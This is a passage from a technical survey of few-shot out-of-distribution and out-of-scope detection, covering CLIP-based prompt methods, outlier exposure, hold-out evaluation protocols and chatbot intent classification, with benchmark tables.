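Even GEL would be hard to use with one shot. A threshold that correctly classifies 95% of either group, known or unknown, misclassifies 74.1% of the other. Setting any threshold is also difficult with so few images. In a 5-shot episode with 25 images, the conformal rule would need 19 for calibration to achieve a 5% false-alarm rate, leaving six for the prototypes.

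Accuracy again poorly predicts detection performance. When Liu, Kang and colleagues raised the number of known classes from five to ten, PEELER's one-shot accuracy fell from 58.3% to 41.9%, but its AUROC rose from 61.7% to 75.0%. They suggest that a more varied set of known classes makes a model more robust to unknown ones. Changing the number of unknown classes had little effect.

### Outside the support set

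The unknown classes in an episode come from the same dataset as the known ones. In *One Representation to Rule Them All*, Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021) call inputs from these unknown classes "out-of-support" and distinguish them from inputs outside the training distribution. If the support set contains pugs and Newfoundlands, a photograph of a Labrador is out-of-support because it comes from the same collection of dog photographs but its class has no labelled example. A handwritten digit would be outside the training distribution.

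Only the support set defines which classes are known, and it may contain just a handful of images. The same class can therefore be known in one episode and unknown in the next. A network that learned to treat Labradors as out-of-distribution would fail as soon as someone added Labradors to the support set.

Kvinge and colleagues state what this requires of the features. They add a fixed "generic" point g to the prototypes and reject an image if it lies sufficiently closer to g than to any prototype. For an image x of class c, with prototype p_c, the right decision in every episode requires

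‖h(x) − p_c‖ < ‖h(x) − g‖ < ‖h(x) − p_c′‖

for every other class c′. The first inequality makes the detector accept Labradors when their prototype is present, and the second makes it reject them when only other breeds are. Ordinary classification requires only that p_c be nearer than the other prototypes, so features that classify well can still break the second inequality.

In 5-shot tests on CIFAR-100, with the encoder trained on other CIFAR-100 classes, the generic point gave an AUROC of 90.2%, compared with 88.6% for the distance to the nearest prototype without a generic point.

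### Detection by matching text

A vision-language model can define the known classes by their names, without images of them. CLIP, the model used in most of this research, has an image encoder and a text encoder. They were trained on 400 million image-text pairs to produce similar feature vectors for each image and its text.

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turn this into a detector called Maximum Concept Matching (MCM):

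1. For each known class, encode a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog".
2. Encode the new image and compute its cosine similarity sᵢ to each sentence.
3. Apply softmax to the similarities and take the largest probability.
4. Flag the image if that probability is below a threshold.

The similarities cover a narrow range, so MCM ranks images approximately by the gap between their best and average similarities, as ODIN does with logits. For example, a photograph of a dog with a best similarity of 0.30 and an average of 0.15 has a gap of 0.15. A photograph of an unlisted object with a best similarity of 0.24 and an average of 0.16 has a gap of only 0.08, so MCM rates it as less familiar.

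Softmax discards the overall level of the similarities, which hurt detection in the earlier fox example. Ming and colleagues find that softmax improves detection with CLIP. An unfamiliar image's best similarity can be as high as a familiar image's, but an unfamiliar image tends to match all the class names about equally well. The gap between the best similarity and the average therefore separates the two groups better than the best similarity alone.

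Researchers call MCM a "zero-shot" method because computing its score requires no labelled images. Setting its threshold does require them, because Ming and colleagues choose the threshold that accepts a given share of familiar images, such as 95%.

In the usual test, ImageNet's classes are the known classes, and the unfamiliar images come from iNaturalist (wildlife), SUN and Places (both scenes) and Texture. With ten known classes, MCM had an average FPR95 of 0.3%, so it missed almost no unfamiliar images. FPR95 was 32.6% with 100 classes and about 43% with all 1,000. A longer list of class names gives an unfamiliar image more chances to match one of them well.

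### Tuning the prompt on a few images

CoOp (Context Optimization) uses labelled images to improve the sentences. It replaces the words around the class name with 16 vectors, which are the same for every class and don't have to correspond to real words. Training adjusts these vectors so that each labelled image matches its own class better than any other class, and leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged.

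Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, found that CoOp with one image per class made detection slightly worse than no training at all. Average FPR95 was 44.8%, compared with 42.8% for MCM. Their own method, LoCoOp, reached 40.2%. Chen, Li and Chen (2024), in *Dual-Adapter*, give the full curve and add a method that needs no training. The table shows average FPR95 and then AUROC, in percent:

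| Images per class | CoOp | LoCoOp | Dual-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 / 90.0 | 40.2 / 91.5 | 34.4 / 92.3 |
| 2 | 41.8 / 90.5 | 38.9 / 91.6 | 33.8 / 92.3 |
| 4 | 40.4 / 90.9 | 36.9 / 92.0 | 32.9 / 92.4 |
| 8 | 38.5 / 91.3 | 36.0 / 92.3 | 34.1 / 92.3 |
| 16 | 36.8 / 91.9 | 34.0 / 92.7 | 30.5 / 93.6 |

For comparison, MCM with no training images has an FPR95 of 42.8% and an AUROC of 90.8%. "One-shot" here means one labelled image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the training sets are much larger than the five images of a one-shot episode.

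The results differ greatly between the four test sets, which the averages don't show. With one shot, CoOp was worse than MCM on iNaturalist, with an FPR95 of 43.4% against 30.9%. It was better on Texture, at 50.6% against 57.9%, and one or two points worse on the two scene datasets.

Miyai and colleagues attribute the damage to the backgrounds of the training images. Suppose the only training image of a dog shows it on a lawn. Training adjusts the prompt so that the sentence about dogs matches this image more closely, which can also bring the sentence closer to grass. An unfamiliar picture with a lot of grass may then match "dog" too well. Many training images with different backgrounds would have only the dog in common.

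LoCoOp uses the backgrounds as examples of what the known classes are not:

1. CLIP divides each training image into a 14 × 14 grid, giving 196 regions with their own features.
2. LoCoOp computes class probabilities for each region. If the image's true class is not among the region's 200 most likely classes, it treats the region as irrelevant.
3. It trains the prompt to give irrelevant regions evenly spread probabilities, so that they match no class in particular.

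The loss is L = L_CoOp − λH, where H is the entropy on the irrelevant regions and λ is 0.25. One image can supply a hundred or more such regions, so the method is feasible with a single shot.

The results only partly support this explanation. LoCoOp improved most clearly on the two scene sets, which resemble backgrounds, and beat MCM on both. On iNaturalist, it lowered CoOp's one-shot FPR95 from 43.4% to 38.5%, still well above MCM's 30.9%. LoCoOp's way of removing the influence of backgrounds therefore reversed about 40% of CoOp's increase over MCM on that set.

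Changing the score can help more than adding images. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds the best match of any single image region to the MCM score. This lowered the untrained model's average FPR95 from 42.8% to 35.5%, a bigger gain than CoOp got from 16 images per class. LoCoOp combined with this score reached 33.5% with one image per class and 28.7% with 16. But on iNaturalist, LoCoOp was worse than the untrained model, with an FPR95 of 24.6% with one image per class and 16.1% with 16, compared with 15.2%.

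### Why it helps to leave the network alone

Damage from tuning is much greater when training changes the whole network. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several ways of adapting pretrained image models that use no text. These are some of their AUROC figures on ImageNet, in percent:

| Images per class | Energy score, all weights tuned | Energy score, only the last layer trained | Nearest neighbour, all weights tuned | Nearest neighbour, features unchanged |
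|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.1 | 87.6 | 76.0 | 85.9 |
| 4 | 78.9 | 89.9 | 83.1 | 87.2 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 91.2 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
| All | 91.1 | 91.7 | 90.4 | 85.4 |

With two images per class, tuning all the weights made the energy score 18.5 points worse. With the same number of images, the nearest-neighbour score was ten points worse on the tuned features than on the original ones. That score uses no classification layer, so the features themselves had got worse. With 16 images per class, the nearest-neighbour score was better on the tuned features.

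Dong and colleagues conclude that tuning on a few images erases general knowledge that detection needs. An image model trained on many kinds of object has features that separate foxes from dogs. When tuned on two images each of dogs and cats, the model can lose those features if it can tell dogs from cats without them.

### Newer methods

The CoOp and LoCoOp scores date from 2023, and later methods, such as Dual-Adapter, have overtaken them. Dual-Adapter keeps the original CLIP features and stores those of the labelled images. It splits the 512 features into a more informative half and a less informative half, then makes a separate prediction from each, one for and one against each class. Its results are probably too optimistic, because Chen and colleagues searched for the best settings during testing and chose the wording of the negative sentences based on the unfamiliar dataset, which someone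 building a system could not do in advance.

Fang, Easwaran and Genest (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection*, report an average FPR95 of 30.9% with one shot and 30.6% with eight for their method, AMCN. They list 31.1% and 32.3% for SCT, an earlier prompt-tuning method. AMCN learns a separate threshold for each class and uses sentences about both known and unknown classes. It takes the names of the unknown classes from other datasets, so it relies on some outside information about what might appear.

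Adding seven images per class barely changed FPR95 for AMCN and slightly worsened it for SCT, although AUROC rose by more than a point for both. One possible reason is that the pretrained model and the class names already supply most of the information these methods use.

Differences of one or two points between methods mean little, because results for the same method can differ by more than that between papers. Miyai and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 40.2% for one-shot LoCoOp, but it is 37.6% in the comparison that includes AMCN. That 2.6-point gap is larger than the two points by which one-shot CoOp fell behind the untrained model.

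Much of the work from 2026 needs no labelled images. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) operates only at test time, without training samples, and *TTL* (2026) also learns text at test time. *CLASP* (2026) selects among the model's layers for zero-shot detection. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares images with a preset list of negative labels, which name things outside the known classes. If "dog" is a known class and "fox" is on the list, a photograph that matches "fox" better than "dog" is easy to reject. Learned prompts improve this method further, so tuning is still useful.

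### Whether the model has already seen the "unknown" classes

CLIP's 400 million training pairs very probably include many pictures of the plants, animals, scenes and textures that serve as unfamiliar images in these tests. Ming and colleagues count an input as unfamiliar if it belongs to none of the known classes, regardless of the model's pretraining data. By that definition, a fox is unfamiliar to a CLIP detector whose known classes are dogs and cats, even if CLIP was trained on thousands of fox pictures with the word "fox" in their captions.

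Such a test measures how well the detector identifies inputs outside the listed classes. It provides much less information about inputs that are new to the model itself. For example, a low FPR95 on iNaturalist is weak evidence that CLIP would detect a newly designed product or a rare disease.

The same problem can arise without text. Kvinge and colleagues trained an encoder on some of ImageNet's classes and tested it on the others, with five shots. The distance to the nearest prototype had an AUROC of 95.0%. But the encoder started from standard ImageNet weights, which come from training on all 1,000 classes, so it had almost certainly seen the "held-out" ones. The best 5-shot AUROC in the miniImageNet table is 82.3%. The test classes there also come from ImageNet, but the split keeps them out of training. The two experiments also differ in image size and network, so the overlap may not explain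 the whole gap.

Kvinge and colleagues then applied the encoder to other datasets without retraining it. AUROC was 95.3% on fruit, 85.5% on handwritten characters, 80.1% on CIFAR-100, 72.7% on textures and 59.4% on types of aircraft. Overlap with the pretraining data can't fully explain these differences, because handwritten characters look nothing like ImageNet photographs and still scored higher than textures. Aircraft types resemble one another closely, which probably made them hard to separate. Training the encoder on other classes from the same dataset raised AUROC to 99.5% for the characters and 88.6% for CIFAR-100.

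A cleaner test would use unfamiliar classes that did not exist when the model was trained, or compare classes that are common in the pretraining data with equally distinctive ones that are rare. If a system's unfamiliar inputs will be everyday objects, overlap with the pretraining data helps, and the published scores may be a fair guide. Someone sorting aircraft by type has more reason to expect an AUROC near 60%, even with five examples per class and a network pretrained on more than a million images.

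## Whether a few examples of unfamiliar inputs help

Most of the detectors described so far learn only from familiar examples, but they could also be trained on a few unfamiliar ones. The dialogue dataset CLINC150 includes out-of-scope queries for this purpose. Similarly, someone with a classifier of dogs and cats could collect ten photographs of foxes and train the detector to reject them. The detector will then probably reject other foxes, but it may not reject wolves or sofas.

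Outlier exposure (2018), the best-known method of training on unfamiliar inputs, teaches a classifier to spread its probability evenly across classes when given inputs from a large and varied outside set. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that such a set isn't always available, and that training outliers rarely represent everything a detector will meet in use.

### One to ten known outliers per class

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how few outliers are enough. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar dataset, Mahalanobis distance on this network had an AUROC of 96.2%, compared with about 85% for the best earlier method. They then added outliers:

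1. Take a few labelled images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.
2. Compute the network's features for these images and for the CIFAR-100 training images, without changing the network.
3. Train a new last layer on the features, with 110 outputs for the 100 known classes and the ten outlier classes.
4. Score a new image by the total probability of the ten outlier classes.

Outliers are so rare in this training set that they could have almost no effect on the new layer. Fort and colleagues therefore repeat each outlier image until the classes are about equal in size. With one image per outlier class, each image appears 500 times.

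These are the AUROC figures, in percent, with and without the fine-tuning on CIFAR-100:

| Outliers per class | Fine-tuned network | Pretrained network only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 88.7 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 92.9 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 93.3 |
| 10 | 99.5 | 95.7 |
| 100 | 99.7 | 97.7 |

Using ten outlier images in total raised AUROC from 96.2% to 98.7%, but the method of scoring inputs also changed, so the outliers may not account for the whole gain. Fort and colleagues suggest that a few outliers are enough because fine-tuning gathers the features of each class into a tight cluster. Without fine-tuning, even ten outlier images per class gave worse results than Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned network with no outliers.

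The method also worked on bacterial DNA, where ten examples of each outlier class raised AUROC from 77% to 86%. With CLIP, the names of the outlier classes can replace example images. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names to the 100 known class names raised AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7% without training.

In all these tests, the unfamiliar inputs came from classes that the detector had been shown or told about. That is realistic for a system whose builders retrain it whenever a new kind of outlier appears, which is one of the uses Fort and colleagues have in mind. The tests provide no evidence about classes that nobody anticipated. Only the outlier examples were scarce, since the familiar data had 500 images per class.

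### Why a K-class classifier may be the wrong model

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a classifier trained on K known classes is the wrong model for detecting unknown ones. Training rewards the classifier for learning features that separate the known classes from one another, so it may never learn a feature that only separates them from an unknown class, such as foxes.

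On this view, the standard scores measure either how unusual an input's features are or how sure the classifier is about which known label to assign. Neither is the same as unfamiliarity, because a classifier can confidently label an unfamiliar input with ordinary features and be unsure about a familiar input with unusual ones.

Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. Conversely, ImageNet photographs that contain several objects get uncertain predictions even though they are familiar, and logit-based scores separated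 them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, the detector has to find it. Li and colleagues gave Mahalanobis distance an unfair advantage by keeping only the feature directions that worked best for a particular unfamiliar dataset. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped most with one dataset made detection worse on others, so what a detector learns from outlier examples may not transfer to other kinds of outliers.

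They also argue that Bayesian methods address the wrong uncertainty. With enough familiar data, the sampled networks converge on the same predictions, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their test, a Bayesian last layer on fixed features got worse at detection as its training set grew. The Bayesian digit classifiers of Raina and Schmah improved with more data, possibly because their whole networks were trained, which improved the features too.

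The argument shows that training on known classes doesn't guarantee that a model will detect unknown ones, but it doesn't show that detection will usually fail. AUROCs above 90% are common in the experiments described earlier. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes helps, but they found that hard cases improved slowly. Even for the largest model they tested, any score based on its features would have an error above 5% on unfamiliar classes similar to ImageNet's.

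Critics also object to outlier exposure because the classifier still has only K possible answers. The method improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection on most of the test sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers in training. It also lowered accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than 10%. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images can also make it unsure about unusual images of classes it knows, such as a dog in a raincoat.

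### An extra class for everything else

The natural way to correct the model is to add a class K + 1 for "none of the above". Li and colleagues tried this with two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboard and porcupine, and trained the extra class on pictures of cups and skyscrapers. They then tested the network on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes.

The network caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing language-model representations of the class names. They conclude that an extra class works only for unfamiliar inputs similar to those used in training. The missed animals are near-OOD inputs, which builders need the most help detecting.

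Two outlier classes are very few, and a broader collection can do much better. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network pretrained on ImageNet to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy". The extra class had 1,600 varied photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. Shah tested detection on three datasets that played no part in training. These are the AUROC figures in percent:

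| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves only, maximum softmax probability | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Fine-tuning with an energy loss | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The extra class did not lower accuracy on the leaves. It was trained on pictures from ImageNet-O but also caught cars and flowers. Unless cars and flowers count as resembling ImageNet-O, this is a clear counterexample to the idea that an extra class catches only what resembles its training pictures.

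However, the known classes here are unusually narrow. They are all apple leaves, so a network can learn what an apple leaf looks like and reject everything else. Classes such as keyboards and porcupines share no such common appearance. Shah treats flowers as near OOD, but the study did not test a leaf with an unlisted disease, which would be much nearer. Also, 1,600 images are more than "a few", although they may be easy to collect when almost any photograph will do.

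### Holding out the whole outlier dataset

Researchers usually check a detector fitted on outliers by testing it on other images from the same outlier dataset. This rules out memorizing individual images, but the detector could still have learned to recognize only that dataset, such as pictures of house numbers, rather than unfamiliar pictures in general.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the difference. They divided the familiar test images into halves A and B, and divided each outlier dataset into halves as well. For each outlier dataset in turn, they compared two protocols:

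- **Within:** fit the detector on A and one half of the outlier dataset, then test it on B and the other half.
- **Hold-out:** fit the detector on A and halves of all the *other* outlier datasets, then test it on the same images as before.

The two protocols differ only in the source of the outliers used to fit the detector. Lee and Kang use "inflation" to mean the drop in AUROC from the first protocol to the second, the hold-out protocol. The hold-out protocol is closer to deployment, where unfamiliar inputs come from a source that was not used to fit the detector.

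They also needed a baseline fitted without outliers. If d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to class c, their baseline score, VarRatio, is

log min_c d_c − log Var_c(d_c)

It is high when an input is far from every class and about equally far from all of them. The table shows AUROC in percent, first within and then held out, averaged over six networks for CIFAR-100 and eleven for ImageNet:

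| Detector | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no outliers | 80.8 → 80.8 | 89.1 → 89.1 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 85.2 → 80.4 | 92.1 → 90.2 |
| Linear fit on all the features | 94.5 → 74.7 | 98.9 → 91.7 |

On CIFAR-100, a linear fit on the features seems to improve AUROC by almost 14 points under the within protocol, but on a new dataset (the hold-out protocol) it is six points worse than using no outliers. The gap between the protocols is even larger at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, where the miss rate is 26.2% under the within protocol and 79.8% under the hold-out protocol, compared with 72.7% for VarRatio. On ImageNet, the outliers improve AUROC on new datasets by about 2.5 points, compared with almost ten under the within protocol.

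Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the inflation. On ImageNet, Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores as inputs and replaced the linear fit with increasingly large networks, up to 540,000 parameters. The within AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, while the held-out AUROC stayed near 90%.

A more important factor is whether the fit can use the identity of the known class that an input lies near. Suppose the training outliers are foxes, whose features lie close to "dog". A fit given the distance to each class can learn to flag inputs that are close to "dog" in a certain way, but this doesn't help it detect an unfamiliar sofa that lies close to "armchair". Lee and Kang tested this by sorting each input's class distances from smallest to largest, which keeps the values but hides which class each one belongs to. On CIFAR-100, sorting reduced the inflation from 16.8 points to 6.8 and raised the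 held-out AUROC from 76.1% to 80.0%.

For linear fits, the loss has a simple geometric form. Let Δ be the displacement from the average familiar input to the average input of an outlier dataset, measured in standard deviations. The best direction for detecting that dataset points along Δ and separates the two groups by ‖Δ‖. A direction fitted on other datasets, at an angle θ to Δ, separates them by only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The loss is therefore

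‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

With a displacement of 2, the best direction gives an AUROC of about 92%. A direction 60° away from it reduces the separation to 1 and the AUROC to about 76%. On the ImageNet networks, cos θ averaged 0.91 for fits that could not identify the nearby class and 0.42 for those that could.

More varied outliers reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Lee and Kang fitted the unsorted class distances on a single outlier dataset, the average held-out AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 67.0%. With five datasets it reached 76.1% and was still rising, but it remained below VarRatio's 80.8%. Each dataset supplied thousands of images for fitting, so a shortage of outliers did not cause the problem.

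Tuning a single constant is much safer. Many papers choose one setting of their detector on an outlier dataset that the benchmark designates for validation. Lee and Kang did this for the weight α in the score min_c d_c − α Var_c(d_c). AUROC was 80.7% on CIFAR-100 and 89.4% on ImageNet, within 0.02 points of the results when they chose α on the other outlier datasets. The designated dataset is also one of the benchmark's test sets, so the check isn't fully independent. Tuning did no harm, but the tuned score barely improved on VarRatio, which has no constant to tune.

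Fort and colleagues' curve comes from a "within" test, since the training and test outliers belong to the same classes. Their 98.7% may therefore be weak evidence of how well the detector would handle an eleventh class. A builder with outliers from several sources can check this by holding out one source at a time for testing.

### A few labels and a large unlabelled mix

Outliers can also come from unlabelled data, such as the photographs that users upload to a deployed classifier. *STEP* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies a setting with few labelled familiar images and a large unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. They label 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 25 per class, and 400 of CIFAR-100's, or four per class. The mixture contains the remaining training images and most of a 10,000-image set from Tiny ImageNet or LSUN.

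With so few labelled images, the covariance matrix is unreliable, and so are long Mahalanobis distances. STEP relies on them only between close neighbours:

1. Train a network on all the images without labels, using contrastive learning. This makes the features of two altered copies of an image similar and those of different images dissimilar.
2. Estimate the class centres and the covariance matrix from the labelled images.
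3. Link every image to its 12 nearest neighbours by Mahalanobis distance.
4. Learn a projection P that spreads the images out while preserving the distances between neighbours.
5. Score each image by its distance to the nearest class centre after the projection.

If MD is the Mahalanobis distance, the fourth step is to

maximize Σ ‖Pxᵢ − Pxⱼ‖ over all pairs, subject to ‖Pxᵢ − Pxₙ‖ = MD(xᵢ, xₙ) for neighbours

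Chains of neighbouring images should connect familiar images to a labelled class and keep them close to it. Images of foxes that have few links to the dogs can move away from them. In practice, Zhou and colleagues penalise neighbours that move farther apart than their Mahalanobis distance, rather than strictly forbidding it.

These are some of the AUROC figures, in percent. The Mahalanobis method had the help of an extra validation set with outliers, which STEP did not use:

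| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250 labels | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 59.1 | 86.9 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 labels | LSUN, resized | 69.1 | 90.4 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 labels | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 54.5 | 73.9 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 labels | LSUN, resized | 52.1 | 78.5 | 98.2 |

Much of this performance comes from the unlabelled training rather than the projection. On the first row's pair of datasets, a plain Mahalanobis distance on the contrastive features reached 91.0%. Spreading the images out without the neighbour constraint lowered this to 79.6%, while the full method raised it to 95.6%.

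Zhou and colleagues tested STEP on the same unfamiliar images that were in its unlabelled mixture. The results therefore show how well STEP sorts a collection it already has, which is useful for cleaning a dataset but less informative about future inputs. They also tested it on outliers absent from the mixture and report similar performance. But in the example they describe, the known outliers were resized Tiny ImageNet images and the new ones were cropped versions, so both came from the same source.

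*Exploiting Mixed Unlabeled Data* (Sun and Wang, 2022) provides a stricter test by reporting detection separately for outlier classes that appear in the unlabelled mixture and for those from other datasets. Its method, AIOL, uses the classifier's confidence to pick out unlabelled images that are probably familiar or probably unfamiliar. It then trains the classifier to be more confident on the first group and less confident on the second, with heavy random alterations to add variety.

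The next table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, first for outlier classes in the mixture and then for other outliers. MCD is an earlier method that trains two classifiers to disagree on unlabelled images. FixMatch, a general method for learning from unlabelled data, treats all of it as familiar.

| Method | ImageNet pictures in the mixture | House numbers in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
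| Labelled images only | 66.2 / 65.1 | 54.2 / 66.4 |
| MCD | 98.4 / 83.7 | 97.3 / 57.7 |
| FixMatch | 44.6 / 85.4 | 40.2 / 93.2 |
| AIOL | 99.9 / 96.9 | 100.0 / 93.4 |

With house numbers in the mixture, MCD detected other house numbers almost perfectly but did worse on everything else than a classifier trained without outliers. Lee and Kang found the same pattern with labelled outliers. AIOL avoided it, but on other outliers it was no better than FixMatch, which is not designed to learn from the house numbers as outliers. Its advantage there probably came from the unlabelled familiar images. ImageNet's thousand varied classes were more useful, and with them AIOL beat FixMatch by 11.5 points on outliers from other datasets.

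FixMatch was worse than chance on outliers in the mixture, because it trains on its own confident labels, including wrong ones for unknown classes.

AIOL performed almost as well with few labels as with many. With ImageNet pictures in the mixture, its AUROC on other outliers was 96.1% with 250 labels and 97.0% with 4,000. Over the same range, the AUROC of the classifier trained only on labelled images rose from 52.5% to 76.8%. But AIOL also had more than 45,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images in every case, so these results apply to builders who have many familiar examples but few labels.

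Detection can also be worse when the outliers are not labelled. Shah mixed the 1,600 ImageNet-O photographs with about 1,500 unlabelled leaves and trained a detector with WOODS, which is designed to flag as much of the mixture as possible while limiting false alarms on known leaves. AUROC was between 76.2% and 87.4% on the three test sets, lower on each than with outlier exposure, which used the same photographs labelled as outliers.

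More recent work still favours unlabelled data from deployment. *LoD* (2025) argues that such data are free to collect and, unlike outliers gathered by researchers, reflect the unfamiliar inputs a system actually receives. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) gives error bounds for a method that first separates probable outliers from the unlabelled data and then trains a detector on those outliers. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) uses the unlabelled data to help place unknown inputs in broader categories, so an unknown fox might be classified as an animal.

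Deployment data represent future inputs only as long as the same kinds of outliers keep arriving. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines the task so that the outlier classes in the test data can be entirely different from those in the unlabelled data.

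## Dialogue systems and requests outside their scope

A task-oriented dialogue system, such as a bank's chatbot or the assistant on a smartwatch, supports a fixed list of request types, called intents. A classifier matches the user's words to one of these intents, so that a question about a balance leads to an account lookup. An out-of-scope query matches none of them. Such queries are inevitable because most users don't know exactly what a system can do. Small training sets are normal because each chatbot's developers usually write the examples themselves and may supply only a few per intent.

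A dialogue system can answer a query by carrying out the action for the most likely intent, refuse it with a fallback reply that asks the user to rephrase or explains what the system supports, or escalate it to a language model or a person. If the system misses an out-of-scope query, it answers a different question or does something nobody asked for. If a false alarm leads it to refuse a supported query, the user usually has to try only once more. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats misses as the more serious error.

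False alarms do more harm when a chatbot escalates queries to people, because a familiar query escalated by mistake takes up time that someone else may need. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) models customer support as a chatbot backed by a limited number of human agents, and notes that IT helpdesks and fraud screening have the same structure.

Most studies report out-of-scope recall, the share of out-of-scope queries that the system flags. A system that flags every query has perfect recall, so a second measure is necessary. It may be in-scope accuracy, which counts a flagged in-scope query as an error, or precision, the share of flagged queries that are out of scope.

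### CLINC150 and the effect of fewer examples

Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 from queries written by crowd workers. It has 22,500 in-scope queries covering 150 intents, with 100 training examples for each intent. It also has 1,200 out-of-scope queries, such as "how are my sports teams doing", with 100 for training and 1,000 for testing. Even when the instructions were designed to produce out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the queries workers wrote were out of scope.

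The team tested seven classifiers. In one setup, the classifier learned "out of scope" as a 151st class. In another, it flagged a query as out of scope if no intent's probability reached a threshold. The table shows out-of-scope recall, in percent, for five of the classifiers. "Halved" means 50 training examples per intent instead of 100.

| Classifier | Extra class, full data | Extra class, halved | Extra class, 250 out-of-scope examples | Threshold, full data → halved |
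|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40.3 | 40.9 | 59.2 | 52.3 → 58.9 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 47.4 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 49.1 → 32.4 |
| Rasa | 45.3 | 55.0 | 66.0 | 31.2 → 1.0 |
| Convolutional network | 18.9 | 22.2 | 34.2 | 30.9 → 25.5 |
| FastText | 9.7 | 23.2 | 32.2 | 28.3 → 6.0 |

When the classifiers were trained with an extra class for out-of-scope queries, halving the number of in-scope training examples raised out-of-scope recall for all seven. The number of out-of-scope training queries stayed at 100, so their share of the training set rose from one in 151 to one in 76. This gave the extra class more influence on training, so the higher recall doesn't show that less data helped by itself.

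More varied examples of out-of-scope queries seem to improve recall, apart from the effect of their proportion in the training set. Adding 150 out-of-scope queries to the full training set makes them one in 61, and BERT's recall was then 59.2%. Halving the number of in-scope queries instead makes out-of-scope queries one in 76, a similar proportion, but recall was 40.9%.

With thresholds, by contrast, halving the familiar examples lowered recall for six of the seven classifiers. Recall for Rasa, a platform for building chatbots, fell from 31.2% to 1.0%. Larson and colleagues chose each threshold for the best validation score over all 151 labels, so the out-of-scope label had little effect on the choice. BERT was the exception, perhaps because its pretraining made it less dependent on the examples. Its in-scope accuracy also barely changed.

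In-scope accuracy was about 85% or higher in all of these tests, but the best out-of-scope recall was 66%, so high accuracy on known intents again did not reliably indicate good detection of out-of-scope requests.

### Queries from the same domain

Most out-of-scope queries in CLINC150 have little to do with any given application. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) checked 100 of them in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* and found that only four related to banking and none to credit cards. A bank's customers are more likely to ask for a banking service that the chatbot doesn't offer.

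One study tested out-of-scope queries that resemble the intents a classifier knows. It took the 15 banking intents in CLINC150 and held out five that are similar to the rest, so the classifier might know "bill balance" but not "bill due". It did the same for the credit card intents. It also held out 27 random intents from BANKING77, which has 77 fine-grained banking intents. The study then fine-tuned pretrained language models on five or ten examples per known intent and flagged a query as out of scope when the model's highest intent probability was low.

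These are the results for RoBERTa, generally the best of the five models, as in-scope accuracy and then out-of-scope recall, in percent:

| Known intents | Examples per intent | Held-out intents from the same domain | Remote queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (10) | 5 | 83.8 / 78.4 | 83.8 / 97.0 |
| Banking (10) | 10 | 76.6 / 86.4 | 89.2 / 95.6 |
| Credit cards (10) | 5 | 64.5 / 86.8 | 81.2 / 96.7 |
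| Credit cards (10) | 10 | 81.0 / 83.9 | 87.5 / 94.6 |
| BANKING77 (50) | 5 | 43.0 / 83.1 | 62.1 / 93.9 |
| BANKING77 (50) | 10 | 59.7 / 79.1 | 70.3 / 94.0 |

The 5-shot banking row gives the most direct comparison because in-scope accuracy is the same in both columns. The classifier failed to detect 3% of the out-of-scope queries from other domains and 21.6% of those related to banking.

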